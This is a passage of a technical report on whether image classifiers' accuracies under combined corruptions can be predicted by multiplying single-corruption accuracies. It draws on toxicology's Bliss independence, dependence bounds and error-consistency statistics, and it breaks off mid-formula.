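# Whether the Effects of Combined Input Perturbations on Neural Network Robustness Multiply

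## The question and the product rule

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the list has 1,000 entries. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Test photographs tend to be clear. Cameras in practical use also produce pictures that are out of focus, grainy, dark or badly compressed, and classifiers generally make more mistakes on those. Researchers therefore also measure accuracy on deliberately degraded copies of the test images, and they call a classifier robust if it loses little accuracy on them.

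A perturbation is any change to an input that should leave its correct label unchanged, such as slightly blurring a photograph of a fox. A corruption is a perturbation chosen without regard to the model, such as blur, noise or fog. An adversarial perturbation is one that an attacker finds by searching, within a set budget (for instance, a cap on how much any pixel may change), for a change that makes a particular model err. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally defines robustness to each kind for a classifier f and an image x with label y. Corruption robustness is the average probability that f(k(x)) = y, over corruptions k weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all changes δ smaller than the budget.

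Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unperturbed test images. Single accuracy is accuracy when every image has one perturbation, and joint accuracy is accuracy when every image has two or more. An image survives a perturbation if the model still labels it correctly afterwards. The question is whether joint accuracy can be calculated from the clean and single accuracies alone.

### Why joint accuracy mostly goes unmeasured

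ImageNet-C, the usual test for corruptions, gives accuracies only for single corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 tests. To score a classifier, they add up its error rates on each corruption over the five severities, divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early deep network, and average the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common reference network, scored 76.7 in 2019, and the 7-billion-parameter model in *DINOv3* (2025) scores 19.6. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same scoring method to models that handle images and text together, averaging over 49 corruption types.

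None of this progress directly shows how models handle combinations, because each test applies one corruption at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that people cope with snow, blur, pixelation and "novel combinations of these", but ImageNet-C doesn't test whether classifiers do. A lane-detection model might work in fog and under motion blur but fail when the two occur together. Some newer benchmarks include a few hand-designed mixtures. *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in multimodal models, has six, each with one degradation at its usual strength and the others at a milder setting. The base model averaged 37.0% on these mixtures, and a version trained on degraded images averaged 62.4%.

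Six recipes are a tiny sample of the possible combinations. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) points out that n perturbation types with ℓ levels each, counting "absent" as a level, give ℓ^n configurations, so four types at six levels give 1,296. By this report's own calculation, ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions give 75 tests with one corruption, 2,625 with exactly two, and about 470 billion configurations in all. These counts ignore the order in which the corruptions are applied, which can also matter. A formula that turned the 75 single-corruption measurements into usable estimates for the rest would save a great deal of computing.

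### Multiplying accuracies

The obvious way to predict a model's accuracy under combined perturbations is to multiply its accuracies under each one. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with hypothetical numbers in *TestifAI*, a method for estimating accuracy under untested combinations. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9 under one perturbation, 0.8 under a second and 0.7 under a third. If the perturbations act independently, its accuracy should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. Out of 1,000 images, the first perturbation leaves 900 correct. The second spoils a fifth of those 900, as it would of any other batch, leaving 720, and the third spoils three tenths of the 720, leaving 504. Arif and colleagues do not assume that real perturbations behave this way, and they propose a statistical check for independence.

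The figures 0.72 and 0.504 are raw products, meaning single accuracies multiplied together without adjustment. A raw product can be lower than joint accuracy even when the perturbations are harmless. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and a blur is too faint to change any of its answers. Single accuracy under the blur is then 90%. If a second perturbation is equally harmless, joint accuracy is still 90%, but the raw product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is nine points too low. Each single accuracy already includes the model's errors on clean images, so multiplying counts those errors once per perturbation.

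How much this matters depends on the clean accuracy. TestifAI scores a test by the share of all inputs on which the model is correct, without dividing by clean accuracy, and the five models tested have clean accuracies from 82.2% to 98.4%. By this report's calculation, the raw product for two harmless perturbations would be 1.6 points below clean accuracy for the most accurate model and 14.6 points below for the least accurate. ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet, so its raw product would be 57.9% for two harmless perturbations and 44.1% for three.

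The remedy is to multiply the shares of accuracy that remain, and to bring clean accuracy in once. Let c be the clean accuracy and A and B the single accuracies. The normalised product is

c × (A/c) × (B/c) = A × B / c.

If both perturbations are harmless, A = B = c and the formula correctly returns c. For k perturbations, the normalised product is the raw product divided by c^(k−1), so the gap between the two versions widens with each added perturbation. If the model in the TestifAI illustration had a clean accuracy of 0.95, the normalised products would be 0.758 for the first two perturbations and 0.558 for all three, instead of 0.72 and 0.504.

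The normalised product is also the baseline for defining synergy and antagonism. Two perturbations are synergistic if their joint accuracy is below it, meaning they do more damage together than they would if independent, and antagonistic if their joint accuracy is above it. Using the raw product instead would bias the verdict towards antagonism, because the raw product is always lower when clean accuracy is below 100%. For example, if c = 0.90, A = 0.72 and B = 0.54, the raw product is 0.389 and the normalised product is 0.432. A measured joint accuracy of 0.41 would then count as antagonism against the raw product but as synergy against the normalised one.

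Even the normalised product can contain small errors from the way people prepare test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. Any resulting loss of accuracy is present in both A and B, so the product counts it twice.

### Two rival predictions

The product rule has to be compared with other rules to tell whether a good fit is meaningful. Under the additive rule, the two losses in accuracy are summed, so joint accuracy is c − (c − A) − (c − B) = A + B − c. This would be exact if the two perturbations caused errors on entirely different images and caused no further errors in combination. Under the minimum rule, joint accuracy equals the lower of the two single accuracies. This would be exact if every image classified correctly under the harsher perturbation was also classified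 correctly under both together.

The table compares the predictions for a model with 90% clean accuracy. All the figures are illustrations calculated for this text.

| Single accuracies | Raw product | Normalised product | Additive rule | Lowest single accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% (harmless) | 81.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 85% and 80% (mild) | 68.0% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 80% |
| 45% and 36% (severe) | 16.2% | 18.0% | −9.0% | 36% |

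As long as neither perturbation raises accuracy, the additive rule never exceeds the normalised product, and the normalised product never exceeds the lowest single accuracy. The gap between the additive rule and the normalised product is (c − A)(c − B)/c, which is the product of the two losses divided by clean accuracy. This gap is tiny when both losses are small. In the mild case it is about 0.6 points, not much more than the sampling error of roughly 0.4 points for 10,000 test images. An experiment with two mild perturbations can therefore agree with the product rule without being evidence for multiplication over addition. At high severity, the three predictions are far enough apart to test, although the additive rule can then predict an impossible negative accuracy unless it is cut off at zero.

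### Accuracy and attack success

Some published numbers are success rates, but researchers use "success" for opposite outcomes. Arif and colleagues count a test as a success when the model stays correct. In work on adversarial perturbations, success usually means that the attack caused the model to make an error. For example, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, define the attack success rate as the share of initially correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack.

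If two perturbations act independently and succeed at rates s and t, both fail on an image with probability (1 − s)(1 − t). The combined success rate is therefore 1 − (1 − s)(1 − t) = s + t − st, not the product st.

Suppose the earlier model, with c = 0.90, A = 0.72 and B = 0.54, classifies 1,000 images. It labels 900 correctly without perturbation. Perturbation A leaves 720 of these correct, so its success rate is s = 180/900 = 0.2. Perturbation B leaves 540 correct, so its success rate is t = 360/900 = 0.4. The normalised product of the accuracies is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.432, or 432 correct images. The combined attack success rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, or 468 of the 900 images, which also leaves 432 correct. Multiplying the success rates would give 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which would make the pair of perturbations less harmful than either alone. Under independence, 8% is the share of initially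 correct images that the model would misclassify both under A alone and under B alone.

This example assumes that perturbations only turn right answers into wrong ones, but in practice they occasionally do the reverse. Zimmerli and colleagues estimated attack success from accuracies alone, as (c − A)/c, and compared the estimate with a true count for 36 models and 19 attacks. (They use "attack" broadly, to include overlaid geometric masks and random colour shifts, and many of their attacks are corruptions in the sense used above.) The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because some images that the model had first got wrong came out right after the perturbation and offset some of the new errors.

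The normalised product uses the same ratio, A/c, so it overstates the share of initially correct images that stay correct under each perturbation by a similar amount. Lucky corrections also raise the measured joint accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel, but the accuracies alone are not enough to determine by how much. A gap of two or three points between a measured joint accuracy and the normalised product is therefore weak evidence of synergy or antagonism.

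### Bliss independence

Toxicologists had the product rule long before image classifiers existed. Bliss (1939), in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, sorted the combined action of drugs or poisons into three types. In the first, the ingredients act "independently and diversely". According to *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations*, the aim for this type was to predict the proportion of animals that would die after receiving two toxins with completely different mechanisms. If the toxins kill shares p and q when given alone, the share that survives both is (1 − p)(1 − q). Pharmacologists now call this Bliss independence. Like the classifier version, it can be stated in two ways, as survival shares that multiply or as death rates that combine to p + q − pq.

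*The many dimensions of combination therapy* (Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker, 2024) traces the history and stresses that the formula was a reference point for "no interaction". Researchers compare a mixture with it to classify the mixture as synergistic or antagonistic. The product rule for classifiers can also serve as a reference point, even where it predicts badly, because the size and direction of its error are informative.

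Pharmacologists also normalise. *Additive Dose Response Models* scales every record to the untreated response, so that survival at zero dose equals 1. In a worked example from *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations*, two drugs each hold tumour growth to 40% of the untreated level, so the predicted growth for the pair is 16% of that level. Similarly, if a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and each perturbation alone reduces it to 36%, which is 40% of the clean level, the normalised product is 16% of 90%, or 14.4%.

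A well-known alternative to Bliss independence is Loewe additivity, under which two drugs do not interact if a portion of one can replace a portion of the other without changing the effect. Loewe additivity adds doses, whereas the additive rule above adds losses. Its supporters cite a sham experiment in which someone unknowingly combines a drug with itself. A drug should not interact with itself, but Bliss's formula can imply that it does. Nyhoegen and colleagues answer that Bliss meant his formula for drugs with different sites of action, and Loewe meant additivity for drugs that share one. Blurring a picture twice is more like doubling the dose of one drug than combining two different drugs, which is some reason to expect the product rule to do worse on pairs of similar corruptions.

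Bliss's scheme also allowed for correlation between animals' susceptibilities to the two poisons. In the version given in *Drug Combinations* (Vakil and Trappe, 2019), the combined effect is a + b(1 − a)(1 − r), where a is the share affected by the stronger agent, b the share affected by the weaker one, and r the correlation. At r = 0 this is the product rule. At r = 1 the weaker agent adds nothing, so the combined effect is a, which corresponds to the lowest accuracy under any single perturbation.

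With lethal poisons, r is hard to measure because an insect killed by one poison cannot be tested with the other. A classifier, however, can label the same image blurred, then noisy, then both. The image-by-image results give its union accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under both perturbations when each is applied alone. This differs from joint accuracy, which is measured on images that carry both perturbations at once.

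## The two assumptions behind the product rule

The product rule makes two assumptions. The first is that whether an image survives one perturbation is independent of whether it survives the other. The second is that the number of images that survive the combined perturbation equals the number that survive both perturbations when each is applied alone. Either assumption can be false while the other is true, and if both are false, the errors can offset each other and leave the product about right.

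### Dependence and interaction

Suppose we make three copies of a random test image, one with perturbation A, one with perturbation B and one with both. Let A, B and J be the events that the model labels the first, second and third copy correctly. Then P(A) and P(B) are the single accuracies, P(J) is the joint accuracy, and P(A and B) is the union accuracy. We assume for now that if the model mislabels a clean image, it also mislabels every perturbed copy, so a correct label always means survival.

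The raw product misses the joint accuracy by P(J) − P(A)P(B). Subtracting the union accuracy and adding it back splits this error into two parts:

P(J) − P(A)P(B) = [P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)] + [P(J) − P(A and B)].

The first bracket measures the dependence between failures under each perturbation separately. It is zero if the two outcomes are statistically independent, positive if images that fail under one perturbation tend to fail under the other, and negative if they tend not to. Measuring it doesn't require applying both perturbations to an image at once.

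The second bracket measures interaction, the net effect that appears only when the perturbations are combined in one image. Images that survive each perturbation alone but fail under the combination lower it, and images that fail under at least one perturbation alone but survive the combination raise it. An interaction of zero could therefore mean that there are no images of either kind or equal numbers of both.

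For the raw product, the dependence term also includes the repeated counting of clean errors. Restricting every probability to images that were correct when clean removes that part:

P(J | clean) − P(A | clean)P(B | clean) = [P(A and B | clean) − P(A | clean)P(B | clean)] + [P(J | clean) − P(A and B | clean)].

Multiplying both sides by the clean accuracy turns the left-hand side into the joint accuracy minus the normalised product.

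Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images. Of these 900, 720 survive A and 630 survive B, so the normalised product predicts that 720 × 630 / 900 = 504 will survive both together. The table shows how the 900 images might divide when the perturbations are applied separately, with the numbers expected under independence in brackets.

| | Survive B | Fail under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
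| Survive A | 560 (504) | 160 (216) | 720 |
| Fail under A | 70 (126) | 110 (54) | 180 |
| Total | 630 | 270 | 900 |

The dependence term is 560 − 504 = +56 images. Of the images that survive A, 78% also survive B, compared with 39% of those that fail under A. This difference is far too large to be chance, because with these totals, the number of images surviving both (top left) would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 under independence.

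If 470 images survive the joint perturbation, the interaction term is 470 − 560 = −90, and the net error of the normalised product is only −34 images, or 3.4 points of accuracy. With 504 joint survivors, the terms would be +56 and −56, and the product would be exactly right even though both assumptions were false.

This matters when someone applies the rule to a new case, because the two terms may not change together. If retraining removed the interaction but left the separate results unchanged, joint accuracy would rise to 56.0%, but the prediction would stay at 50.4%.

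A statistical test of the product can also miss the problem. Arif and colleagues propose checking for independence by comparing the measured accuracy under a pair of perturbations with the product of the single accuracies, but this can detect only the sum of the two terms. In the example, the raw product is 0.454 and the joint accuracy is 0.470. The gap is about one standard error for 1,000 images, so this pair, tested alone, would pass as independent. The gap between the joint accuracy and the normalised product of 0.504 is 2.2 standard errors, which would usually count as a failure.

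*Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a study of models that take text, images and audio, uses "interaction" differently. It defines an interaction term as joint accuracy minus the additive prediction, with a positive value meaning that the corruptions overlap. In the example, the additive rule predicts 720 + 630 − 900 = 450 survivors, so the actual 470 would give a term of +20 images. The same 470 is 34 fewer than the normalised product predicts and 90 fewer than the number of images that survive both perturbations when each is applied alone. Only the last comparison isolates the effect of combining the perturbations.

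Bliss distinguished correlation between susceptibilities from synergy. As Vakil and Trappe explain, his correlation, r, belongs to the category of independent action, and synergy is a separate category in which the effect depends on the proportions of the mixture. The separate results in the example correspond to r = 0.44, since 560 lies 56/126 of the way from the independent prediction of 504 to the maximum of 630. Fitting r to the joint result alone would give −0.27 and lead to the wrong conclusion that images weak against one perturbation tend to be strong against the other.

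### What the single accuracies leave open

Published tables often give clean and single accuracies, and sometimes joint accuracy, but they rarely give union accuracy. The single accuracies do limit it. In the example, no more than 630 images can survive both perturbations separately, because only 630 survive B. At the other extreme, A spoils 180 of the 900 images and B spoils 270. If no image is in both groups, 450 are spoiled and 450 are left. Union accuracy must therefore lie between 45% and 63%. In general, with c, A and B as the clean and single accuracies,

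max(0, A + B − c) ≤ union accuracy ≤ min(A, B).

These are called the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is the additive rule, cut off at zero, and the upper bound is the minimum rule. Using either rule instead of the product rule therefore amounts to assuming no interaction and the most extreme dependence possible, which is negative for the additive rule and positive for the minimum rule.

Unless the lower bound is cut off at zero, the distance between the bounds equals the smaller of the two accuracy losses. Here that is 18 points, so the dependence term could range from −54 to +126 images. Given 470 joint survivors, the interaction term could range from −160 to +20, so its sign is unknown. For the mild pair compared earlier, with single accuracies of 85% and 80%, the bounds are only five points apart, so dependence can have only a small effect.

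The bounds apply to union accuracy, not joint accuracy. If joint accuracy falls outside them, there must be some interaction. In the example, if only 430 images survived the joint perturbation, at least 20 images would have to survive each perturbation alone but fail under the combination, whatever the dependence. If more than 630 survived, some images would have to fail under one perturbation and recover when the other is added. Apart from sampling error and the measurement problems below, accuracies alone can establish an interaction only when joint accuracy falls outside the bounds.

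### Wrong answers that become right

Lucky corrections, which made A/c overstate survival by about three points in the data from Zimmerli and colleagues, can distort it much more.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked such reversals in 13 models that answer questions about images. The test used 849 multiple-choice questions and 19 corruptions, applied one at a time at five severities. Across all pairs of clean and corrupted images, the models were right both times in 39.91% of cases, right and then wrong in 12.04%, wrong and then right in 4.82%, and wrong both times in 43.23%. Clean accuracy was therefore 51.95% and corrupted accuracy 44.73%. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is 86.1% (calculated for this text), but only 76.8% of the initially correct answers stayed correct.

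The gap would be smaller on an ordinary test. Sui and colleagues chose their questions from a pool of 4,000 partly because corruption changed three small models' answers to them. The questions were also multiple-choice, which gives an unsure model a fair chance of guessing correctly. They attribute many of the corrections to unstable predictions rather than real improvement.

How much reversals distort the ratio depends on the clean accuracy. If s is the true survival rate and g is the share of initially wrong images that the perturbation corrects, then

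A = c × s + (1 − c) × g, so A/c = s + g × (1 − c)/c.

In the data from Sui and colleagues, g is about 10% and c is about 52%, which inflates the ratio by 9.3 percentage points. The same g in a model with 90% clean accuracy would inflate it by only 1.1 points. The ratio can even exceed 1. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many models that handle images and text do better on some tasks when the images are degraded. If a mild blur raises accuracy from 60% to 61.5%, A/c is 1.025, which can't be a probability.

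Ordinary image classifiers have reversals too. Yang, Amer and Jiang (2021), in *Compression Helps Deep Learning in Image Classification*, tested two ImageNet classifiers on each original validation image and ten JPEG versions of decreasing quality. Compressing every image to the same quality lowered accuracy. But when a selector given the correct label picked the best of the 11 versions for each image, accuracy rose by 5.6% on average. For roughly one image in twenty, the classifiers got the original wrong and at least one compressed version right. For one photograph, the correct label ranked second on the original, with a probability of 37%, and first on the most heavily compressed version, with 72%. Yang and colleagues suggest that compression had removed more of the background than of the object. Any single quality setting would correct the errors on fewer images than the best of ten.

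The same figures give a rough estimate of how far reversals in joint accuracy offset the inflated ratios. Suppose two corruptions each have the average effect that Sui and colleagues measured, and initially correct answers survive them independently and without interaction. The normalised product is then 0.4473² / 0.5195, or 38.5%, while 30.7% of all answers are correct when clean and survive both corruptions. If the joint corruption also corrects a tenth of the initially wrong answers, joint accuracy is 35.5%. The product is then three percentage points too high, even though both of its assumptions hold.

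The bounds also loosen. In the 1,000-image example, if the 100 images that were wrong when clean can become right when perturbed, the lower bound on union accuracy drops from 45% to 35%. Researchers who have image-by-image results can avoid these problems by discarding the images that were wrong when clean and counting how many of the rest stay right under perturbation. They can't make that correction from published accuracies alone.

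### Guessing and the chance floor

Products can also fall below the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for a ten-class model. If two corruptions each leave such a model with 20% accuracy, the raw product is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and with 90% clean accuracy the normalised product is 4.4%.

The 10% floor holds even if the model doesn't guess at random. If the corruptions destroy all useful information and the model gives every picture the same label, it is still right 10% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each class. Any other answers unrelated to the true labels give the same expected score. A corruption could push accuracy lower only by systematically making images of one class look like images of another.

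Vision scientists have a standard correction for guessing. If P is the measured share of correct answers and γ is the share expected from guessing, usually one divided by the number of options, the corrected share is

P* = (P − γ) / (1 − γ).

Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023) used the correction for guessing in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* to compare experiments on recognising objects surrounded by clutter. Their participants chose among nine letters, so the correction lowered 70% correct to 66%. The usual justification is that guessing is an independent process, in which the observer either recognises the target or picks an option at random. Kurzawski and colleagues say that calling the result the "true" rate makes sense for yes/no tasks but not for identifying letters. They still use the correction for letters because it puts experiments with different numbers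 of options on one scale. Image classification is also an identification task, so the correction is only an approximation there.

To build it into the product rule, correct the clean and single accuracies, take the normalised product, and convert the result back into an ordinary accuracy. This simplifies to

predicted joint accuracy = γ + (A − γ)(B − γ) / (c − γ).

For the ten-class model, the prediction becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 11.25%, just above chance. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, γ is 0.1% and the correction rarely matters, but it can matter a lot on four-option questions. With c = 0.80 and A = B = 0.50, the correction raises the normalised product from 31.3% to 36.4%.

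This floor does not apply to adversarial attacks. A model that has lost all useful information to a corruption still gets some answers right by chance, but an attacker who knows the right label can look for a change that makes those answers wrong. The attacker can keep trying until the model gives any of the nine wrong labels. Even if the model made a fresh random guess on every attempt, only 1% of images would stay correct after two attempts and 0.1% after three. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero, and a product of 4% is possible.

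Applying the correction to adversarial results can produce implausibly high predictions. Suppose two attacks each leave 2% accuracy on a ten-class task where clean accuracy is 90%. A − γ and B − γ are then both −0.08, so their product is positive, and the corrected formula predicts a joint accuracy of 10.8%, more than five times the accuracy under either attack alone. The uncorrected normalised product gives 0.04%.

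### Three or more perturbations

Three events can be independent in every pair without being independent as a set, so checking each pair of perturbations doesn't guarantee that all three are independent together. Arif and colleagues write that if blur and scale, scale and contrast, and contrast and blur each prove independent, the three together are "likely independent as well under realistic scenarios". They would then estimate accuracy under all three by multiplying the accuracies under each one alone.

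For a counterexample, take 1,000 images that a model classifies correctly when clean, divided into four groups of 250. Assume the perturbations don't interact, so an image survives a combination exactly when it survives each perturbation alone. The table gives two possible models.

| Group | First model: survives | Second model: survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blur, noise and fog | none of them |
| 2 | blur only | blur and noise |
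| 3 | noise only | blur and fog |
| 4 | fog only | noise and fog |

In both models, 500 images survive each perturbation and 250 survive each pair, exactly as independence predicts. For all three together, the product rule predicts 125, but the actual number is 250 for the first model and zero for the second.

These two models have the same single and pair results, so any formula that uses only those results makes the same prediction for both. Vakil and Trappe describe one such formula from cancer research, the pairs model. It predicts the effect of a mixture of N drugs by multiplying the surviving shares for all the pairs and raising the result to the power 1/(N − 1). Here it gives (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25)^(1/2) = 0.125, the same wrong answer as the product of the single results.

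The example depends on each perturbation spoiling half the images. With milder perturbations, the product rule can be off by much less. The next table gives the possible range for the share of images that survive all three perturbations when each is applied separately and every pair is exactly independent. The ranges were calculated for this report.

| Survival under each perturbation | Product for all three | Possible range |
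|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | 72% to 73% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 48% to 52% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 28% to 37% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0% to 25% |

As far as dependence is concerned, the step from pairs to triplets is therefore safe for mild perturbations and unsafe for severe ones. These ranges don't measure interaction. A network might handle an image correctly under any two of blur, noise and fog but fail when all three are present, and no test on pairs would reveal it.

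## Why the same images tend to fail under different perturbations

Some photographs are easier to recognise than others. A network may still recognise a fox that fills the frame under either blur or noise, but misclassify a small fox half hidden in grass under either one. This is the simplest reason why failures under separate perturbations would be positively dependent, and it applies even if blur and noise have nothing else in common.

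### Shared difficulty

Consider only the images that a model labels correctly when clean. Let a be the probability that a particular image survives perturbation A, and b the probability that it survives B. These probabilities can come from random details of the perturbations, such as the exact pattern of the noise. Assume that the two outcomes are independent for any one image. The share of images that survive both perturbations separately is then the average of a × b over all the images, which is

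mean(ab) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b).

The product of the means is the normalised product's prediction, as a share of the initially correct images. The covariance, cov(a, b), is the average of (a − mean(a)) × (b − mean(b)). It is positive if images with a better-than-average chance under A tend to have one under B too.

Suppose half the images are easy and survive perturbations A and B independently with probability 0.9 each, while the other half are hard and survive each with probability 0.5. Average survival is 0.7 under each perturbation, so multiplying the averages gives 0.49. But 81% of the easy images and 25% of the hard ones survive both, for an average of 0.53. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance between the two survival probabilities, since every image is either 0.2 above the mean under both perturbations or 0.2 below it under both. Easy images make up 64% of those that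 survive A, so B causes a smaller share of them to fail than it would in the full set.

The next table shows the share of images that survive every perturbation when each is applied separately, as calculated for this report. Average survival under each perturbation is 70% in every row, and the rows differ only in how much the images vary in difficulty.

| Survival probability under each perturbation | Two perturbations | Three | Five |
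|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every image | 49.0% | 34.3% | 16.8% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half | 53.0% | 42.7% | 31.1% |
| 1.0 for half, 0.4 for half | 58.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| 1.0 for 70%, 0 for 30% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The first row is the product rule and the last is the minimum rule. With five perturbations, even the moderate spread in the second row makes survival nearly twice what the product rule predicts.

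Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. Several teams would write versions of one critical program, hoping that when one version failed, another would work. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a probabilistic model of errors that coincide across versions. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's key idea was that the demands on a program vary in difficulty. Independently written versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the image case, images correspond to demands and perturbations to program versions.

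Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, give direct evidence that some images survive perturbation more often than others on a fixed classifier. They made many copies of each image, randomly rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels, and recorded the share that the model labelled correctly, for three architectures on each of three datasets. In one illustration, a network correctly labels two photographs of birds. It also labels every rotated copy of one bird correctly, but assigns rotated copies of the other to three different wrong classes.

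The weak images were concentrated near the boundaries between classes in the model's internal representation. Images near a boundary could plausibly also be fragile under blur or noise. But Zhong and colleagues tested the classifiers only with rotations and shifts, so their results show that a varies but don't show whether a and b vary together.

### Do errors fall on the same images?

Vision researchers have a standard statistic for whether errors coincide, although they use it to compare two observers instead of two perturbations. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. If two observers have accuracies p and q and err independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

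expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency, written κ, is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by one minus the expected agreement. It is 1 if the observers get exactly the same images wrong and 0 if their errors overlap only as often as chance predicts.

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained networks with human volunteers at sorting the same pictures into 16 categories. The main tests used 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three, the networks agreed with one another more than the people did. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and wiring. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures, so the pictures that are hard for networks are not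 the same ones that are hard for people.

The same statistic, κ, could be calculated from one model's results under two perturbations. Any agreement beyond chance is split equally between images that survive both and images that fail under both, so the dependence term is κ × (1 − expected agreement) / 2. By this report's calculation, κ is 0.19 in the half-easy, half-hard example and 0.33 in the earlier example where 560 of 900 images survived both perturbations separately. If κ were 0.7 and each perturbation left 70% of images correct, 64% would survive both separately, compared with the 49% predicted by the product. Geirhos and colleagues found high values of κ, but they compared different models on the same pictures, so their results do not show that κ is this high between perturbations.

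*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems that would also affect that measurement. When accuracies are equal, κ can be read as the probability that one observer copies the other's response instead of answering independently. When accuracies differ, the maximum κ is lower (0.74 in the 900-image example), so a low κ between a mild corruption and a severe one may reflect the mismatch in accuracy. The second problem is that κ is noisy. In the paper's simulations, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

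The agreement between networks seems to come largely from the images. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained 13 variants of a ResNet-18 set-up, changing, for example, the architecture, the optimiser or the order of the data. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, all 13 networks were right on 48.2% and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69.05%, so if all images were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on only about 0.8% of images and all wrong on almost none (calculated for this text).

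Eleven much more varied models, including a vision transformer and OpenAI's CLIP, gave a similar result. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. Wrong labels in the dataset explained only a small part of this pattern. Volunteers shown one "trivial" and one "impossible" image could tell which was which 81% of the time, so the difficulty is at least partly visible to people.

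Meding and colleagues then removed both extreme groups and recalculated κ on the remaining images. It fell sharply, often almost to zero. The shared-difficulty model predicts this fall because it assumes that errors are independent among images of equal difficulty. But part of the fall comes from how the images were selected. With only two models, removing every image on which they agreed would leave only disagreements. Meding and colleagues point out that two models in a larger group can still agree on the remaining images, so the selection doesn't guarantee a drop.

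These figures are more relevant to the raw product than to the normalised one, which excludes images that are misclassified even when clean. The covariance could be large if the "trivial" images are still classified correctly under most corruptions and the other initially correct images are not, but the test on clean ImageNet images cannot show whether this is the case.

The more recent *Modality Fault Lines* also compares models, measuring how much the failures of 14 overlap on clean and corrupted inputs. For each pair of models, it divides the number of examples that both fail by the number that at least one fails. The average across pairs rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.42 under the strongest combined corruption of text and images, and to 0.49 when audio was corrupted too. Under the same conditions, the number of examples that at least ten models failed rose from 17 to 103 and then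 to 122.

This measure does not correct for chance. Two models that independently fail 30% of examples would have an overlap of 0.18, and two that independently fail 60% would have 0.43. An increase like the one in *Modality Fault Lines* could therefore come from more errors, without any increase in shared difficulty.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) tested one fixed ResNet-56 classifier under several perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same class had the lowest accuracy under most natural corruptions, and it was much weaker than the others under frost and pixelation. A different class, cats, had the lowest accuracy under adversarial perturbations. Natural corruptions therefore seem to share some difficulty that adversarial perturbations don't, although class averages don't measure differences between images within a class.

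### The corruption overlap score

A different statistic, the corruption overlap score, sounds as if it measures shared failures. It actually measures how much training on one corruption helps a network with another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, designed it to reveal when a benchmark gives some kinds of corruption too much weight. It relies on a robustness score, R, which is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the same ratio that appears in the normalised product. For a pair of corruptions, the procedure has six steps:

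1. Apply each corruption to a copy of the training set.
2. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings: a standard one on clean images, and two others that each also see one of the corruptions.
3. Apply each corruption to a copy of the test set.
4. Measure all three networks' accuracy on the clean test set and both corrupted ones.
5. Divide each corrupted accuracy by the same network's clean accuracy to get R.
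6. For each corruption, take the improvement in R from training on the other corruption, and divide it by the improvement from training on that corruption itself. Average the two fractions, and replace a negative average with zero.

If m1 and m2 are the networks trained with corruptions 1 and 2, and R₁ and R₂ are scores on those corruptions, the overlap score is

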